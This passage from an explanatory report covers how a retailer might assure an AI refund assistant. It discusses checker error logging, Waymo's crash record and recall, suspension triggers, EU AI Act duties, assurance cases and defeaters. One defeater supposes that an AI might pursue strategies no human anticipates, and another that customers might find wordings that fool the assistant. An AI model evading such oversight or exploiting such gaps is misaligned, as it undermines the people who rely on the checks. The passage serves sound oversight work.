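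Recording the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but after one failure it makes a very large difference. In one case, an assessor who knew the type needed about 10 trillion further correct decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor whose log recorded only "one failure". If that assessor also could not rule out that a good monitor almost never makes one of the two kinds of error, no number of further correct decisions was enough.

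For example, the retailer may believe that a good refund checker sometimes stops correct payments but almost never lets a wrong one through. A false alarm is then unsurprising, but a missed wrong payment is strong evidence that the checker is not good. If the log records either error only as "checker error", the retailer may treat a miss as a false alarm and regain confidence in the checker too soon.

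These are worst-case figures, so most assessors would need less evidence. Salako and Muhammad also assume that the recorded types are correct. When the types are missing, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

For each request, the refund log should record the configuration, the kind of request, what the assistant proposed, what the checker did and what the shop finally paid. After an audit, staff can add the type and size of any error and who judged it.

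### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo, which carries passengers in driverless cars, has one of the largest public records of a model-based application in service. In September 2026, it published results for more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Fewer crashes |
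|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% | 357 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets. The comparison covers the same areas and period and counts crashes regardless of fault, according to Waymo (2026). Waymo's crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of crashes with their report numbers (Waymo (2025)), so outsiders can check its work.

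The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right. There is much less evidence about deaths. By the RAND calculation, showing that the cars match human drivers takes 275 million miles without a fatality, and at least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. According to the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of one in September 2025, fell, and was hit by another vehicle.

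An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, supports the general result. Because Waymo must report minor incidents that ordinary drivers would not, the researchers first judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, only 22% of the 736 reports they reviewed, which covered all automated vehicles, met that standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate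 was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal in the US while children are getting on or off. The school district in Austin had reported about 20 such incidents that school year, several of which happened after Waymo updated the software to correct the fault. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

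The crash figures could not have revealed this fault. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes, so the crash rate per mile improves slightly. Someone had to count how often the cars met a stopped school bus and how often they failed to wait. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes keeping a separate failure probability for each driving situation, which would help here only if someone had listed stopped school buses as a situation.

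In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. It acted before the weakness showed up in crash figures, at least in Phoenix, where the federal data contained no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction. It kept the cars running on other roads.

### When to restrict, suspend or revalidate

The retailer should decide before release what would make it shut the assistant down. If it waits until something goes wrong, the people who want to keep the assistant running will find reasons to wait longer.

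| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The sequential score reaches 5 | Double the audits and look for a common cause |
| The score reaches 20 | Return to approval by clerks |
| More than one-sixth of requests are complex | Restrict the assistant to simple requests until staff have tested the new mix |
| Any duplicate payment, or any wrong payment above £200 | Suspend all payments by the assistant |
| The log or the checker stops working | Suspend payments until it works again |
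| A new model, tool or set of refund rules | Return to approval and revalidate the affected evidence |

The lower threshold of 5 has up to a 20% chance of a false alarm, which is acceptable because the response is only some extra checking. Suspension is more disruptive, so it needs stronger evidence or a more serious event. The fifth row requires no evidence of failure, because without a log the retailer would not know whether the assistant was failing.

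One named person should be responsible for these decisions, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The retailer might choose its head of payments, who answers for losses, rather than the manager who promised savings from the assistant. That person needs the authority to stop payments without asking the supplier, and should practise doing so, because a switch that nobody has tried may not work. The retailer should write down what evidence it would need before resuming payments. After a duplicate payment, for example, it might require a repair, a new test of the payment code and another period in stage 3.

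### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Providers must have a written plan for monitoring each system after release, and must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. They must report serious incidents to the authorities once they establish a link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after they learn of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Organisations that use such a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

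These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

A refund assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, because handling refunds is not on that list. The retailer would then have to secure the same things by contract, including access to the logs, prompt notice of faults at other shops and the right to switch the assistant off.

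## Putting the evidence together and deciding

Whether its rights come from law or a contract, the retailer still has to decide whether to let the assistant pay refunds. The retailer now has test results, a proof about the payment code, measurements of the checker and a record of live use. An assurance case arranges this evidence so that a reader can see which part of the claim each item supports and which parts have no support.

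### Where a case is compulsory

Engineers usually call the document a safety case when the claim is about safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases* that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need one before approval. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) add in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that some rules for medical devices and air-traffic control also require one. For self-driving vehicles, the best-known standard that calls for a safety case is UL 4600. Bloomfield and colleagues say that UL 4600 and Britain's PAS 1881 both set high-level objectives, expect a structured case and let developers choose how to meet the objectives.

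Under older standards for safety software, the developer gives each safety function a level from 1 to 4 and looks up the required precautions in a table. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that this approach does not work for machine learning. The strictest level corresponds to one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 occasions, while classifiers for common tasks typically get one in every 10 to 1,000 wrong, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions. No table lists precautions that would close that gap. Developers can instead use an assurance case to argue that the precautions they chose, including guards around the classifier, are enough for their system.

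None of these standards was written for refunds, so the retailer has to require a case in its contract or write one itself.

### A case for the machine-learned part

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York, has six stages. Each stage produces part of the argument about the machine-learned component. Developers write that part by filling in a template with their own requirements and results. Suppose the refund checker includes a classifier that decides whether a customer's photograph shows damaged goods.

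| Stage | What it contributes | For the photograph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the wider system needs from the component, and where it will work | It must rarely accept undamaged goods as damaged |
| 2. Requirements | The same need in terms a tester can measure | It labels at most 1 in 200 photographs of undamaged goods as damaged |
| 3. Data | Reasons to think the examples represent the task | Photographs cover every product type, poor light, and goods that are dirty but intact |
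| 4. Learning | Reasons for the choice of model and training method | Developers explain why they preferred this model to the others they tried |
| 5. Verification | Results on examples that the developers never saw | Testers measure the error rate for each product type |
| 6. Deployment | Evidence that the component still works inside the system | Testers check photographs after the shop's app has compressed them |

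The second stage is easy to underestimate. In the guidance's driving example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position. Developers turn this into a rule that the box the model draws around each person may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Testers can measure this, and critics can question whether 10% is strict enough. If the final tests show failures in poor light, the developers collect more data or reconsider the requirement.

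AMLAS does not cover the wider system, so someone must use other methods to identify the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable and show that the component's requirements are the right ones. That last point is an assumption in the AMLAS argument. The classifier could meet its requirement perfectly while customers send photographs of somebody else's broken kettle. Adler and Klaes recommend building the whole case from modules whose assumptions must match. If the classifier's module assumes sharp photographs, the app's module has to show that the app delivers them.

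Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not language models. The retailer could not complete stages 3 and 4 for its language model anyway, because another company chose the data and trained the model. The retailer has to make up for this with more testing and tighter limits on what the model can do.

### Looking for reasons why the case is wrong

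A developer can fill in every template and still have a weak argument. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes stricter rules, mainly that each step should be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. In many existing assurance cases, the supporting claims only make the conclusion likely, and nobody writes down what could still go wrong.

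Suppose the supplier concludes that its test was sound because the requests were typical, the marking was correct and the tested software is the software the shop will receive. All three claims could be true and the result could still be misleading if the supplier left out runs that timed out. To make this step deductive, the supplier must add and support a side claim that nothing else could have spoiled the test. While looking for that support, it will probably notice the missing runs. Bloomfield and Rushby find a similar gap in their own example, where a report says that software passed N tests. Almost any software will eventually pass N tests if failures don't count, so they change the claim to N successes in a row and no other failures.

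They also want the case to record defeaters, the specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim, such as a wrong payment of £250 when the limit is £200. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the supplier may have checked its answer key against last year's refund rules.

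Evidence also has to distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure of this is

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and P(e | not c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A weight near zero means that the evidence is almost useless. If the supplier picks 20 easy cases, a good assistant might pass them all 95% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, which gives a weight of 0.03. For 2,995 random requests without a wrong payment, the chances are 74% for an assistant that fails 1 time in 10,000 and 5% for one that fails 1 time in 1,000, and the weight is 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating such figures. They think that asking the question and answering "low", "medium" or "high" already helps.

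Some doubts will remain. A case meets their standard if its authors have searched thoroughly for defeaters, no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, and someone has knowingly accepted the other doubts. A separate team can make the search harder to fake by writing a countercase, which argues that the claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which defence staff and outside experts looked for defeaters to their argument templates for autonomous systems.

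### When one piece of evidence strengthens another

A second piece of evidence adds much to the first only if the two are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The retailer can check this by asking what would make each piece misleading and whether anything else in the assurance case would reveal the problem.

| Evidence | Misleading if | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on past requests | Customers now ask for different things | Audits of live requests |
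| Proof about the payment code | The payment company pays twice for one instruction | A comparison with bank statements |
| Tests of the checker | The assistant and the checker read the same faulty rules | Faults that testers plant in the rules |
| Service record | Nobody notices overpayments | Random audits |

Suppose the retailer starts with even odds that the claim is true. The supplier sends a clean report on 3,000 requests, and the retailer judges that such a report is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. A consultant's report then confirms the result. If the retailer multiplies by ten again, the odds become 100 to 1, a probability of 99%, and its doubt has fallen from 9% to 1%.

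But the consultant only recalculated the figures from the supplier's spreadsheet. If the supplier misread the returns period, both reports contain the mistake. The second report rules out an arithmetical error and little else, so the retailer's confidence should stay close to 91%. If the consultant had drawn 3,000 new requests and marked them from the written rules, the retailer could reasonably have applied a second factor close to ten.

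### Numbers and judgement

Confidence in the whole case can be calculated from a probability for each claim, but the result is very sensitive to those probabilities. If the steps are deductive and the supporting claims are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each claim. With 20 claims at 95% each, that is 36%. Claims that are not independent need a fuller statistical model of how they affect one another. If some steps are not deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby add up the doubts instead, and 20 doubts of 5% leave no guaranteed confidence. At 99.5% per claim, both methods give about 90%, but hardly anyone could tell 95% from 99.5% by judgement.

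More elaborate methods have problems too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments. By altering the proposers' own examples, the reviewers got implausible results from all 12. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler method, which is to count how many of the known defeaters have been resolved. Even with nine out of ten resolved, the remaining defeater could be serious enough to undermine the argument.

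A verbal rating such as "high confidence" can hide a disagreement that a number would expose. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks. The paper calculates confidence because the result may help in comparing one part of a case with another, though it expresses doubt that the result has an absolute meaning. Few practitioners seem to work this way. The paper cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

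Numbers are useful to the retailer where someone has counted something, such as wrong payments or the errors a checker missed. Whether the list of defeaters is complete is a matter of judgement, and a percentage would hide that. Rough figures can still show which doubts deserve attention. If lowering the guessed probability of one claim from 95% to 80% would reverse the decision, the retailer should find better evidence for that claim first.

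### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe. A safety case completed the year before had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) describes the findings of his official inquiry into the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. The Ministry of Defence had left the whole case to the manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. When officials signed it off during a slide presentation, about 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that later proved fatal. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation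 of deviance*, put the cost of the safety case at more than £400,000 and found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying.

Because of that assumption, the people who wrote the safety case had settled on its conclusion before they started. Haddon-Cave found the same pattern in other military safety cases, which he called "self-fulfilling prophesies" because they argued that equipment was safe instead of examining why it might not be. He also warns that diagrams can make this worse, because the claim that the system is safe goes in the top box and everything below is there to support it.

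Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, raises a broader objection based on confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and find some. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson also complains that safety work often starts too late and concentrates on compliance instead of building safety into the product. A refund supplier that writes its case in the week before the contract deadline would be open to both criticisms.

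### Whether assurance cases work

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the organisation that carries the risk write them with the people who operate the equipment. British regulators' guidance reflects some of this. ONR's *Safety cases*, the nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, has an appendix on the Nimrod failures, and MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for military aircraft, has a chapter on the same traps.

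*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends the safety cases that offshore oil companies in Britain and Australia must submit. Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a real problem but says this is why those countries rely on a strong regulator to challenge each case. He points out that fixed rules have the same problem, since they amount to a claim that anyone who follows them will be safe. He found no source for Leveson's statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson helped set up both countries' systems, so he is not a neutral judge.

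His answer to confirmation bias depends on someone capable challenging the case. A retailer has no regulator to do this for refunds, so if the only person who reads the supplier's case is the manager who promised the savings, Leveson's criticism applies in full.

There is little evidence to settle the dispute. Habli and colleagues at York, who develop safety-case methods themselves, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main review of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and the reports of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. Nobody will pay to build the same dangerous system with and without a safety case to compare the results. A 2003 study by the consultancy Vectra, quoted by Wilkinson, reported good support for the view that the British rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had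 never examined their operations so systematically before. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefit justified the cost.

There is some reason to think that writing a case makes people notice hazards, but no good evidence that it prevents accidents or leads to better decisions than a well-designed set of rules does. Habli and colleagues add that most other safety activities are equally unproven. For the retailer, this favours a short case that its own clerks help to write.

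### Proposals for AI systems in 2026

Recent proposals try to adapt the method to software that keeps changing. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply their approach to a government system that evaluates tenders. They offer templates for problems that rarely arose in older cases, including updates by a model provider that the system's owner does not control. Another template is for tasks without an agreed right answer, where the owner can argue only that the new system is no worse than the present arrangement. That argument is only as good as the comparison, and the existing system may never have been formally assessed. Nobody has measured the error rate of the retailer's clerks, for example.

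Other work concentrates on defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to describe and manage them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case with a table of defeaters, some of them openly left unresolved. One defeater in the table is that an AI system might use a strategy no human would think of, so that comparing it with human ability understates the risk. This would defeat an argument that the system is incapable of doing harm. It matters less in the worked case, which relies heavily on outside controls, and the paper finds good reason to remove the incapability argument. The refund case likewise relies on a payment limit, not on the model being unable to approve a large false refund.

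Herd and Heinemann, whose method updates confidence during use, take from UL 4600 the idea of tying each measurement to a claim. Their arithmetic keeps a lack of evidence separate from bad evidence. After r good results and s bad ones,

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Ten correct payments in an audit give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17, and a hundred give 0.98 and 0.02. The method assumes that successive batches of results are independent, which would be false if one faulty rule caused errors for several weeks. Like the older methods of calculating confidence, it needs testing on real decisions before anyone relies on the figures.

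### The refund assistant's case file

The supplier asks the retailer to accept a broad claim that the assistant can decide and pay all refund requests without a person checking, and make a wrong payment on fewer than 1 in 1,000. The tests on stored requests had left gaps in the evidence on discounted orders, gift cards and returned gifts, so before the live trial the retailer wrote down a second, narrower claim about single items from one order.

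In the trial, the assistant and its checker decided 10,000 live requests while clerks handled them. They would have made 9 wrong payments, and the retailer had allowed 4. It refuses the broad claim. Only 1 of the 9 was among the 8,000 requests about single items, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.06% for that group. Because the narrower claim came before the trial, nobody could have chosen the group to fit the results. The retailer accepts this version:

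> From 1 May to 31 July, the refund assistant will decide and pay refunds of up to £50 for single items from one order, bought by card from the UK online shop by customers who write in English. It will run in the configuration listed on 20 February, with a dated model version and with memory off. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these requests will end in a wrong payment. Clerks will approve every larger refund and handle all other requests. The claim ends on 31 July, or earlier if anyone changes the configuration or the refund rules, or if an agreed trigger for suspension occurs.

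If 70% of single-item refunds are £50 or less, the assistant will handle about 5,600 requests a month, or 16,800 over the period. The claim then allows at most 16 wrong payments, which could cost no more than £800.

| Part of the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Wrong payments are rare | No errors in 3,000 stored requests and 1 in 8,000 live ones |
| No refund exceeds £50 or the price paid | A proof and tests of the payment code |
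| No refund goes out twice | 5,000 live requests without a duplicate, and tests with repeated instructions |
| Clerks catch errors in larger refunds | They found all 29 wrong payments in a practice queue |

The file also lists the main defeaters.

| Defeater | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key repeats a misreading of the rules | A second person marked 300 requests from the written rules and found no disagreement | Closed |
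| The assistant and the checker read the same faulty rules | A different person wrote the checker's rules, and it stopped the errors that testers planted | Closed |
| The provider changes how it runs the model | The supplier reruns 200 stored requests every day | Partly open |
| The assistant has never paid refunds of £20 to £50 alone | Staff audit these twice as often in May | Open |
| A dishonest customer finds a wording that always works | Money goes only to the card that paid, and code allows one automatic refund per customer a month | Open, with limited losses |

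Three doubts remain. Two hundred requests a day are enough to reveal a serious change in the model, but not a doubling of a small error rate. The trial covered refunds of £20 to £50, but clerks still decided them. And nobody can say how often thieves will try to cheat. The head of payments accepts all three doubts in writing, because the payment limit keeps each loss small and a customer who cheats can recover only the price of something he bought. The same evidence would not be enough if the limit were £500.

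Clerks still handle about 4,400 requests a month, so the retailer saves a little over half the work it had hoped to. To include discounted orders, the supplier can repair the assistant and test it again on new requests involving them. An extension beyond 31 July needs a new decision that takes account of three months of audits.

### Checking somebody else's case

A reviewer who did not write the file can work through it in this order:

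1. Read only the claim, and write down what would make it false. Then see whether the authors considered those things.
2. Compare the configuration in the claim with the one in every test report.
3. At each step, suppose that the supporting claims are true and try to describe an assistant for which the conclusion is still false.
4. Ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were false.
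5. Trace the evidence back to its original records, and mark any items that share data, an answer key or an author.
6. Find out which defeaters led to a change in the software or in the claim. If none did, the search may not have been serious.
7. Ask a clerk who handles refunds to read the case and say what is missing.
8. Check that a named person has accepted each open doubt and that someone has the power to stop the payments.

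The fifth step may be impossible if the supplier keeps its records private. The reviewer should then report that the evidence is insufficient, even if the summary looks convincing.

### How much effort a case deserves

The amount of work should depend on how much harm a wrong output can do and whether anyone can undo it.

| | Staff can undo the error | Nobody can undo the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Drafting replies that a clerk edits: a one-page claim and a few dozen test cases | Paying small refunds: a short file like the one above |
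| **Serious harm** | Suspending a customer's account: independent tests, audits and a quick appeal | Driving a car or setting a drug dose: a full case, outside assessors and a countercase |

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest making a case cheaper when less is at stake by weakening its claims or accepting less evidence for them, but not by dropping a supporting claim that the conclusion needs. For the tool that drafts replies, one colleague's opinion might be enough to show that the test messages were typical, but the case would still have to state that they were.
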